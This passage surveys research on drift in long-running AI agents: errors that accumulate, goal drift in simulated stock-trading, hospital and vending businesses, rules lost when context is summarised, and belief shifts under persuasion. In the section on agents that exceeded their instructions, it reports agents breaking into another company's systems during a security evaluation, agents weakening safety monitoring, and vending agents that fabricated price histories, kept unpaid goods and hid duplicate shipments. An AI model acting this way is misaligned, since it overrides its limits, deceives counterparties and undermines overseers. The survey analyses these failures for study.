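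Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot establish whether the failure rate changes during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, like the one in the 200-step example, makes the failure rate appear to fall even if it is constant within every task. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. If the rate is constant within tasks, and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, an agent should be as likely to succeed in both of two runs of a one-hour task as in a single run of a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, succeeding in both one-hour runs should be more likely.

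For the five most capable models in METR's first data release, the double success was more likely. In the second release, the pattern was no longer clear when Zhao used only tasks with measured human completion times. The pattern could also mean that longer tasks become harder for models faster than for people. METR's data therefore don't show whether an agent's failure rate rises or falls during a run.

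There is better evidence that agents recover from many of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents using websites and desktop programs. The agents recovered from 725 of them without help, often within a few steps. Three desktop agents recovered from between 46% and 66% of their errors, and a web agent using GPT-5 recovered from 33%. The paper also reports that recovering from one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type. But these agents got feedback from the programs they were using, so they were not relying only on their own judgement.

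Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and estimated that, depending on the benchmark, 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This is weaker evidence than their experiment, since an agent may instead repeat a mistake because it can't do the task.

### When errors accumulate and when they wash out

The third step of the argument for drift says that uncorrected errors accumulate. Whether they do depends on how quickly they disappear and how many new ones they cause. Let $e$ be the number of new errors per step with a clean history, $q$ the chance per step that an outstanding error gets fixed or stops mattering, and $c$ the number of extra errors per step that each outstanding error causes. If $c$ is smaller than $q$, the average number of outstanding errors settles at

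$$n^* = \frac{e}{q-c}.$$

The earlier example of an agent that settles at about two outstanding errors has $e = 0.1$, $q = 0.05$ and $c = 0$. If each outstanding error also adds 0.03 new errors per step, the number settles at five. If each adds 0.05 or more, the number grows without limit. No experiment has measured all three rates for an agent on open-ended work, and the effect of earlier errors may not be proportional to their number.

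An agent is most likely to recover from an error when it can return to a reliable source or when the result of an action reveals the mistake. Errors are most likely to persist when each step builds on a value that nothing else in the context contradicts, as in keeping a budget or a list of changed files. A running sum is a good model of such work. It is less forgiving than most open-ended work because a single wrong addition makes every later total wrong, whereas a badly worded search may delay an agent by only a minute. Its identical turns may also make a pattern of mistakes unusually easy to continue.

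In another respect the test is too easy. Its words and dictionary stay correct whatever the model answers, but an agent on an open-ended job partly chooses what it sees next. If it decides early on to trust the wrong one of two data sources, it may read only what that source leads to. Restarting with a clean context will not help if the wrong source is still the only one in its files.

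## Keeping to an assigned goal

Goal drift occurs when an agent's behaviour departs more and more from its assigned goal. For example, a coding agent with permission to edit only certain files might gradually start changing others. This differs from relying on the wrong data source, since an agent that does so may still be trying to do its job.

Few researchers have directly studied whether long-running agents keep to an assigned goal. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) initially gathered 1,419 papers for *The Horizon Gap*, their survey of long-running agents. Only 10 of these dealt mainly with why such agents fail, how reliable they are or how to oversee them. Existing experiments suggest that recent agents usually keep to a clearly stated goal, even under pressure to abandon it. They are more likely to stop pursuing it when their context contains a long record of an agent pursuing something else,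 or when the goal drops out of the context.

### A test with a stock portfolio

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) introduced the most widely used test. An agent manages the portfolio of a fictional investment fund. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, sets a single goal, such as maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The agent can buy and sell stocks at each step, which represents one quarter. One group of stocks serves profit and the other serves low emissions, so the agent's trades show which goal it is following.

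A later study, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, scores the portfolio at each step $t$ as

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{A_t - M_t}{T_t}$$

where $A_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $M_t$ is the money in stocks that serve the other goal, and $T_t$ is the total budget. Suppose an agent told to maximise profits has $20 million, with $12 million in high-profit stocks, $4 million in low-emission stocks and $4 million uninvested. Its drift score is $0.5 - 0.5 \times \frac{8}{20} = 0.3$. A score of 0 means that all the money serves the assigned goal, and 1 means that all of it serves the other. Uninvested money counts as half wrong.

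Arike and colleagues instead compared each test run with one in which nothing pushed the agent off course. If the agent put 80% of its available money into the right stocks in the undisturbed run and 60% in the test run, its score was 0.2. Their score for purchases covers the whole run, so an early lapse still counts after the agent has recovered, whereas Menon and colleagues' score returns to zero once the agent has moved all its money back.

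### How the older agents drifted

Arike and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and ran each version of the test 20 times. In one version, messages pushed the agent towards the other goal for 30 steps. News articles described the fund's troubles or its competitors' success, and investors and staff sent emails complaining about the fund's strategy. The agent also received unrelated technical questions as distractions. Once the agent started buying the wrong stocks, other articles praised its new direction. No message told the agent to change its goal.

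All four models drifted when the prompt simply stated the goal. Their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. On the profit goal, the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted the most. Drift nearly disappeared when the prompt also instructed the agent to treat this as its only goal and ignore the other one completely.

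Some of the measured drift may therefore reflect a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. A human fund manager told to maximise profits might also take investors' complaints about pollution seriously. The messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. An agent that gives in to such an appeal may be acting on values it had before the run began.

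The emphatic prompt was not enough to prevent drift when the agent had to switch goals. In this version, the real goal was low emissions, but the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more most models drifted in the ten steps after it. They failed to sell old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never scored above zero for drift in its purchases in 240 runs, but in the hardest version, after 64 steps of pursuing profit, it kept most of the stocks it should have sold. When the researchers asked it to state its goal at the end of each run, it never named the wrong one.

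Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying the behaviour already in their context, much as in self-conditioning. To test whether context length alone caused the drift, they replaced the temporary phase with filler of the same length, and drift was much lower in almost every case. They also emptied the context at the end of the phase but kept the system prompt and the portfolio. Drift then no longer rose with the length of the phase, so a more complicated portfolio was not the cause either.

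The direct test of copying is less convincing. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier responses with a meaningless sentence, more copies led to higher drift scores. But an agent that copies nonsense scores high because it has stopped trading, not because it has adopted another goal. Most correlations between this effect and the models' original drift were also not statistically significant.

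### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models from four developers. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. This is only limited evidence of progress, because the prompt was even more explicit than the one that had nearly eliminated drift in the older models. But GPT-4o-mini still drifted with the same prompt.

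The newer models did much worse when they had to continue a run in which GPT-4o-mini had spent 30 steps drifting from profit towards low emissions. The ordinary versions of Qwen3 and Gemini generally drifted further in the same direction. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but did not fully restore the portfolio. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

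In a harder version, GPT-4o-mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 steps, then failed to switch to profit when it should have. Another model took over ten steps later. Of the models tested in this role, only GPT-5.1 consistently reached a drift score of zero within the next ten steps. Most of the others named the right goal and spent new money on the right stocks, but kept the old stocks. In a similar run without a takeover, Qwen3 described two of its holdings as prime candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

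Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt required existing investments to serve the current goal too. It is a milder failure than adopting the wrong goal, since the agent's new decisions are right and only the old ones remain uncorrected. Clearer instructions can help. After the takeover in the simpler version, GPT-5-mini recovered only partly when the prompt did not mention existing investments, and fully when the prompt did.

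An agent's record of its own actions can have the same effect. In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed its system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the ordinary version of Claude kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing the opposite of its mandate.

Some models may drift because they give too little weight to the system prompt. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority over a user's messages. Menon and colleagues tested this by setting profit as the goal in the system prompt and low emissions as the goal in the user's first message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3 followed it the next most often, although it was among the models that drifted most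 easily after a takeover. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had switched reliably when the system prompt changed. A model's score on this test was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would drift.

Most models recovered better in a second setting, a hospital emergency department where the agent's goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages about deaths and bad publicity pushed it to prioritise the sickest patients instead. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3 still showed notable drift. Menon and colleagues think sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio. An agent with a low drift score in this setting kept seriously ill patients waiting because they had no insurance, so the score does not measure whether the agent behaved well.

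These results come from only ten runs for each stock-trading experiment and five for each hospital experiment. In the simpler stock-trading takeover, every run continued the same GPT-4o-mini record, so the results may partly reflect peculiarities of that record. It is fairly clear that drift can pass from one agent to another, but the ranking of the models is much less certain.

### Forgetting a goal and misapplying it

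An agent may stop pursuing a goal because the goal is no longer in its context, which *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) calls commitment drift. It may also keep the goal but apply it to the wrong thing, which the paper calls binding drift. For example, an agent told to delete an old test database shows commitment drift if it forgets the task and starts reorganising files, and binding drift if it deletes the customer database instead.

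Arjmandi tested the distinction with an agent that played simple interactive games. An ordinary program stored the agent's plan outside the model and checked it at each step. The agent never abandoned the plan with this store in place, but departed from it at almost every step without the store. Even then, it did not start applying planned actions to the wrong objects. Removing the part of the system designed to keep goals matched to objects had no effect on either kind of error.

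This is weak evidence. The main comparison used three runs per condition on one game, and one of the three runs without the store produced no usable score. In the runs without the store, the program worked out what the plan would have been but never showed it to the agent, so the agent's failure to follow it is unsurprising. Binding drift never rose because separate code checked where each action landed. The agent also completed no levels in any of its 52 runs. The distinction is still useful because repeating the instruction helps an agent that has forgotten it, but not one that has misunderstood which database it refers to.

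### Rules that disappear from a summary

The clearest evidence of lost commitments comes from *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), which tested whether rules survive when a model summarises the older part of an agent's history. Early in each session, the agent received a rule, such as never to email anyone outside the company. After some harmless work, someone asked it to do something that would break the rule. The table shows the percentage of 27 runs in which each model broke the rule.

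| Model | No rule given | Rule still in context | After one summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 0 | 30 |

In 81 runs that Chen checked with several models as judges, the agents never broke the rule when the summary included it, and broke it 40% of the time when the summary left it out. Longer context did not cause the violations. GLM-5.1 followed the rule in a long history without a summary, broke it 60% of the time with a summary that omitted it, and did not break it after Chen put it back.

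GLM-5.1's good score in the table reflects the summaries it writes more than the way it acts. On five of the nine tasks, it broke the rule in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. DeepSeek itself broke rules in 16 runs after a summary and in 10 with no rule at all. Chen suggests from this that summarising a rule can be worse than never stating it, but a difference that small could be chance.

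Summarising most increased violations of rules that an agent could know only from its instructions. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Models learn the general norms in training, so they do not depend on the summary for them. An agent could therefore pass a standard safety test after a long run and still break its employer's rules.

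Violations increased as the summaries became shorter. The rule survived 88% of the time with a 300-word limit and 23% of the time with a 15-word limit. Repeating the process also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds. Chen deliberately used tight limits, so agents with longer summaries should lose fewer rules.

In these tests, copying the rule word for word into the context after every summary brought violations back to zero in all seven models. The rules took up only about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed. This method requires no external signal during the run, because the program repeats the rule without assessing the agent's work. But it works only for rules that someone has written down, not for preferences the agent has inferred, such as an employer's dislike of risk learned over many conversations.

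### A simulated year in business

Agents can also stray from a goal while their instructions are still in their context. In *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Every model had some runs that went badly wrong. Some agents misread delivery schedules or forgot orders, and others went off on long digressions from which they rarely recovered. These failures were not clearly related to when the context filled up, so lost text is unlikely to explain most of them.

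The current version starts each agent with $500 and measures how much money it has after a simulated year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ranked first in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with an average of $15,515. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Sol finished with $14,428, Grok 4.7 with $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 with $9,235, which was less than the earlier Claude Opus 5's $11,182. The best agents can therefore run a profitable business for a simulated year without a person correcting them, although sales and deliveries give them constant feedback. They still make far less than the $63,000 a year that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. This gap doesn't measure drift, because an agent can keep to its goal and still make little money by negotiating badly.

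Feedback does not always keep an agent on its assigned goal. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini on very simple 100-step tasks, with no one pressuring them to change goals. Both models could usually keep one quantity near a target. With two independent quantities, they often began well and then pushed one far beyond its target. After each step, the model saw a separate score for each quantity, including a penalty for overshooting. In one run, GPT-4o mini ended almost 11,000 units above a target of 100. Near the end, it was earning a few hundred points per step for adding more and losing over 100,000 for the overshoot.

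In another task, the model had to divide ten units per step between two objectives and keep their totals close. Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even splits, but from step 11 it gave everything to the first objective, which finished at 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. Telling the models explicitly to balance the objectives helped but did not prevent such failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this behaviour to a runaway optimiser, a system that maximises one quantity at the expense of everything else. But their data better fit another explanation they offer, that the models were continuing patterns in their own earlier actions. In the run that overshot by almost 11,000, the amounts rose by five units at a time (310, 315, 320, 325). In another run, the model was already more than 200 units above the target when it began counting its additions down from ten to three. A maximiser would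 have had no reason to slow down, and an agent trying to reach the target would have stopped adding.

The experiment used two small, older models and ten runs per task. The researchers looked for failures by hand and did not report how often each kind occurred. Still, the experiment shows that an agent can drift without outside pressure, even while receiving accurate feedback, so an external signal helps only if the agent acts on it.

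### Whether drift levels off

Like outstanding errors, drift may either settle at some level or keep growing. Let $D_t$ be an agent's distance from its goal after turn $t$, and compare two simple rules:

$$\begin{aligned}
D_{t+1} &= 0.8\,D_t + 2 \\
D_{t+1} &= D_t + 2
\end{aligned}$$

Drift settles at 10 under the first rule, or at 5 if reminders of the goal halve the amount added each turn. Under the second rule, drift keeps growing, and the same reminders only halve its rate of growth.

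Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift in conversations follows the first kind of rule. They had models rewrite a passage under fixed constraints while new requests pulled against those constraints, and also had models play customers with set goals. At each turn, they measured how far the model's probabilities for its next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

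$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)}$$

Here $q_t(y)$ is the probability the tested model gives to the continuation $y$, and $p_t(y)$ is the probability GPT-4.1 gives to it. The divergence is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

The divergence fluctuated around a steady level for each model instead of growing. In the customer conversations, reminding the model of its goal at turns 4 and 7, whether or not it had drifted, lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the responses fitted the customer's goal and character, and its average scores rose from between 2.7 and 2.9 out of 5 to between 3.3 and 3.4.

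To estimate where drift would settle, Dongre and colleagues fitted the line

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

and took the level at which the change is zero, $-a/b$. In the example above, $b$ is −0.2 under the first rule and 0 under the second. They interpret a negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back towards its usual level. But most of their fitted values are close to −1, which means that the divergence on one turn says almost nothing about the divergence on the next. Random numbers around a fixed average would give the same slope. The results do count against rapid growth, but they don't show that anything was correcting the models.

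Some of the estimates are also hard to reconcile with the theory. With reminders, the fitted slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44, which implies that any departure from the supposed resting level would change direction and grow by 44% each turn. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated resting level rose with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. The conversations lasted about eight to ten turns, too few to rule out a slow build-up over hundreds of steps.

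Using GPT-4.1 as the reference causes a further problem. A model that follows every constraint will seem to have drifted if it words its answers differently from GPT-4.1, and any drift the two models share will go undetected. GPT-4.1 saw the original goal, but it also read the same history as the tested model, so the conflicting requests could have influenced both. GPT-4.1 was not perfectly stable either. Dongre and colleagues report that it hardly diverged from itself over ten turns, but their own fit gives it a resting level of 1.8.

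Whether drift levels off probably depends on what remains in the context. In the writing task, the constraints stayed there, so the model could return to them at any turn. Once a summary drops a rule, the model can no longer consult it. If each summary has an 80% chance of preserving a rule, the chance that it survives four summaries is $0.8^4$, or 41%, and it falls further with each additional one. If the rule is copied back in after each summary, it is missing at most until the next copy.

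A supervising agent can also bring another agent back on course. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that monitored another model's search for answers and intervened when it got stuck on a subtask, such as repeatedly looking up a film after finding the actress it needed. Without training, the supervisor raised performance on seven sets of questions by only 1.84 points. After training on the outcomes of earlier searches, it raised performance by 6.66 points, with about one intervention per task. In a team of five agents, the untrained supervisor made results worse. A second model therefore doesn't automatically correct another well, and this one learned to do so from an external signal, the outcomes of earlier searches.

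### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In 2026, agents outside drift experiments also went well beyond their instructions. In August, METR investigated OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation, apparently in large part to learn how the evaluation would score them. In October, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation.

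Such incidents may reflect a tendency the agent had from the start, though they can look like drift because they happen in the middle of long tasks. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.1% chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity. Over 1,000 independent opportunities, its chance of breaking the rule at least once is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Longer runs would then produce more incidents even if the agent never changed.

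An agent can also behave badly while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. In the vending machine business, Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. These agents were still trying to make as much money as possible, so a measure of goal drift might not detect this behavior.

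A developer could tell the two explanations apart by giving a copy of the agent with an empty history the same instructions and opportunity that the original had just before an incident. If the copy breaks the rule much less often, something in the original's history contributed. If it breaks the rule just as often, the tendency was probably there from the start. The agents' apparent interest in how the evaluation would score them suggests a habit learned in training, although they were also communicating and could have spread the idea during the run. If the tendency comes from training, clearing the context or repeating the goal is unlikely to remove it, because every fresh copy has the same weights.

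## When a change of belief or value counts as drift

An agent that learns should sometimes change its mind. If a research agent ends a week of reading with the same opinions it started with, it may have resisted manipulation or ignored everything it read. A belief shift is any change in what a model says or does on a question after its context has grown. Whether that shift counts as drift depends on how it came about.

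Three hypothetical agents each start out 40% confident that a new database is faster than their company's current one. The first reads a sound argument with measurements it can check. The second hears one user repeat the claim twenty times. The third reads ten reports, all written by the company that sells the new database. All three end up 80% confident. The table applies three possible tests for drift to each agent.

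| Agent | Did evidence cause the change? | Would another order have led to the same belief? | Could the agent have predicted the average change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a good argument | Yes | Yes | No |
| Heard a claim repeated | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read only one side | Partly | Yes | Yes, if it knew who wrote the reports |

### Whether evidence caused the change

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The user's first statement may be evidence, but the other nineteen add almost nothing, because a stubborn user would repeat the claim whether or not it was true. The seller's reports are weak evidence because the seller would publish favourable reports about a mediocre database too, so the agent would be wrong to treat them as ten independent tests. A good argument may contain no new observations, but it can show the agent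 that facts it already has support the claim. The test therefore has to count as evidence any reasons the agent can check.

Language models can fail this test. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) gave four models up to ten documents that contradicted their answers to yes-or-no questions. Distinct documents changed 63% to 68% of the answers, while paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77%. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents changed more answers than paraphrases when there were only one or two, but fewer as the number grew. Repetition had less effect when the context already contained a document from each side.

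When a user keeps insisting, a model rarely gives in gradually. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested several kinds of pressure and found that in 84% of the cases where a model ended up adopting the suggested answer, it had already done so after the first push. Plain repetition of the answer led models to adopt it 15% of the time. The effect of repetition also depends on the model. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, rated repeated statements as truer, but GPT-5-nano did not.

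### Whether the order of reading matters

Bayes' rule gives the odds of a hypothesis $H$ after two pieces of evidence, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{P(H \mid A, B)}{P(\text{not } H \mid A, B)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(A, B \mid H)}{P(A, B \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief. Suppose an agent starts at even odds, one report multiplies the odds by 4, and another halves them. The agent ends at 2 to 1, or 67%, in either order. People often break this rule. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Hogarth and Einhorn in which people gave too much weight to early evidence in some cases and to late evidence in others.

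In one test, the order of evidence had little effect on recent models. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, placed one strong experimental result at different points in a list of ten and asked how likely a biological hypothesis was. The position made no measurable difference to GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates. Claude Opus 5 gave the result slightly less weight when it came first, a difference about as large as a change from 50% to 51.5%. But both models overreacted to evidence in general, changing their estimates by more than the eventual outcomes justified. Order had larger effects in other tasks. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a language model could reach different conclusions when the same data came in a different order, while a standard statistical model always reached the same one.

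A belief can depend on the order of the evidence for good reasons. A message that withdraws an earlier figure makes sense only after that figure, and an agent that chooses its own reading will find different evidence if it starts somewhere else. An agent can also pass the order test with a badly founded belief, since twenty repetitions of a claim or ten one-sided reports have the same effect in any order.

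### Whether the agent could have predicted the change

A coherent agent's expected future belief equals its present belief. If $e$ stands for the possible results of its next observation, then

$$\sum_e P(e)\,P(H \mid e) = \sum_e P(H, e) = P(H).$$

For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the exchange rate in its notes is out of date. It is about to run a check that raises an alarm 80% of the time if the rate is out of date and 20% of the time if it isn't. The chance of an alarm is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. After an alarm, the agent should be $0.16/0.32 = 50\%$ confident that the rate is out of date. Without one, it should be $0.04/0.68$, or about 6%, confident. Its expected belief is

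$$0.32 \times 0.50 + 0.68 \times 0.059 = 0.20,$$

which is where it started. The agent can expect its confidence to fall, since that will happen 68% of the time. But the less likely rise is larger, so the average change is zero.

Someone who knows more than the agent can predict the average change in its belief even if the agent has done nothing wrong. A person who knows that the rate is out of date expects the agent's belief to rise to 41% on average, because the check will probably raise an alarm. A predictable change therefore counts as drift only if the agent had the information needed to predict it.

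Whether the agent that reads the seller's reports meets this condition depends on what it knows about their source. If it knows that reports from a seller will raise its confidence from 40% to 80% however good the database is, it should either be 80% confident already or give the reports less weight. If it doesn't know who wrote them, it has updated coherently on misleading material. Its owner would still want the belief corrected, but a better updating rule would not have helped without information about the source.

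An agent that never changes its mind also obeys the expected-belief rule perfectly. The rule can therefore help detect faulty updating, but it can't establish that a belief is true or that the agent learns from evidence.

### Testing models against the expected-belief rule

A sequence whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this idea to test six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models reasoned about future events, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept a research paper. Another model read the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at the beginning and at the end, from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted the line

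$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = M\,b_{\text{before}} + \beta_0$$

to the results for many questions. If the rule holds, the slope $M$, called the Martingale Score, is zero apart from chance. A positive score means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.1, the gap between a belief of 30% and one of 80% would widen from 50 points to 55.

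The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which the model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for contested opinions. Across the whole study, a prompt to think critically lowered the average only from 0.075 to 0.072. On forecasting questions, predictions also tended to be less accurate when the score was further from zero.

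Part of the effect may come from how models write. A text that opens neutrally and closes with a verdict would get a positive score even if the model would have given the same verdict immediately. The score can also miss drift. If one-sided reading raised every belief by ten points, the whole change would appear in $\beta_0$ and $M$ would be zero.

Newer models can do much better on simple problems. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that modern reasoning models came close to exact Bayesian updating in a game of twenty questions, while models without reasoning failed. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' roughly Bayesian updating got worse over extended interactions. That finding matters more for an agent working alone.

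A model's beliefs can also shift when it reads nothing but its own answers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with their earlier answers in view. Those answers contain no new evidence, so the average probabilities should not change. In Llama 3.1 8B they shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Without further help, the answers the model favoured over a long run were right 50% of the time on CommonSenseQA, compared with 78% when it answered directly. Further training could reduce the early shift, but a more coherent model was not always better calibrated.

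### What arguing and reading do to a model's beliefs

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest measurements of belief shift. The researchers asked a model a set of questions, gave it a task that filled its context, and then asked the same questions again.

The task took one of four forms. In a debate, two models argued opposite sides. In persuasion, one model tried to change another's position over ten rounds. In reading, the model received up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. In research, an agent looked up material on such a figure and wrote a report. The debate and persuasion tests used moral dilemmas and safety questions, such as whether to help with a suspicious request. The reading and research tests used 51 survey questions on politics.

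Geng and colleagues measured stated belief by having the model choose between a statement and its opposite. They measured behaviour by giving the model a practical task in which its choice of tool implied a position, much as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each measure changed, with stated belief first.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
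|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |

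These figures show how much the models' views shifted, but not whether the shifts count as drift. GPT-5 shifted in 72.7% of cases when the persuasion technique supplied relevant facts, and in 61% to 66% when it appealed to values, norms, empathy or respected figures. Some of those changes may have been justified, although the facts came from a model that was trying to win. The debates also used safety questions on which the two models had disagreed, so at least one had reason to reconsider. GPT-5 shifted much less after doing research, partly because the questions were different. Geng and colleagues add that research agents tend to collect short excerpts and summaries rather than whole books.

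When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, the models' stated beliefs changed early and then levelled off, while their behaviour kept changing with more rounds. After doing research, GPT-5 changed its stated position in only 1.7% of cases but its behaviour in 9.9%. Asking an agent for its opinions may therefore not reveal a change in its behaviour. Some of the smaller shifts could be ordinary variation, because a model doesn't always make the same choice twice.

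After reading, the models' stated beliefs consistently moved towards the politics of the text, which chance would not explain. The shifts were larger after conservative texts, probably because the models started out leaning progressive. To find out whether specific facts were responsible, Geng and colleagues hid the 10 to 200 sentences most closely related to each survey question. On a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its stated belief in 83% to 90% of cases, about as often as with the full text. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. The result suggests this but does not establish it, because a long book can support a position through general principles in sentences that never mention the topic.

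Input from outside can therefore cause drift as well as correct it. A political book comes from outside the model, but it isn't an external signal about whether the model's opinion is right. An agent with web access can find a test result that corrects it, or a hundred pages that argue for one side. Removing that access protects the agent from one-sided pages but also prevents it from finding corrections online.

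### Separating evidence from pressure

Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026), in *BeliefShift*, tried to measure whether models distinguish evidence from pressure. Their benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of a user talking to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions the user meets new evidence and changes their mind. In others there is no new evidence, but the conversation gives the model an opportunity to nudge them. The model has to estimate the user's beliefs after each session, and an estimate counts as updated if it moves by more than a fixed amount. The main measure for this purpose is the Evidence Sensitivity Index:

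$$\text{ESI} = P(\text{update} \mid \text{new evidence}) - P(\text{update} \mid \text{no new evidence})$$

A model that updates in 80% of sessions with evidence and 30% of sessions without it scores 0.5. A model that always updates or never updates scores 0. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o scored 0.42 and the small Llama 3 8B scored 0.19.

Myakala and colleagues also report that models good at following real changes in a user's beliefs were worse at resisting drift, but their separate score for drift is doubtful. It compares the direction of the model's update with the direction of the user's change. When the user's belief hasn't changed, the formula gives a perfect score however far the model's estimate moves. The benchmark also measures how well models track a user's beliefs, so it doesn't show how well they keep their own beliefs from drifting.

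Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, made a similar comparison using models' own answers. Simulated users pressed seven models to abandon right answers and wrong ones in the same words. The users gave no arguments, so a model had to re-examine the question to tell a correction from manipulation. The measure of how well it did so is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $H$ is the rate at which the model gave in when the user was right, $F$ is the rate when the user was wrong, and $z$ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gave in to 69% of right users and 16% of wrong ones would score 1.5. A model that gave in to everyone at the same rate would score 0.

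The two GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether the user was right or wrong. Five of the seven models were more likely to give in when the user named a textbook they could not open, while more forceful wording had little effect.

Instructions to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made models less likely to change their answers at all. When users claimed authority, such an instruction cut how often Llama conceded to those who were wrong from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama conceded to those who were right from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna also conceded less often to both groups, without getting better at telling them apart. An agent that resists every attempt to change its mind is protected from manipulation but hard to correct.

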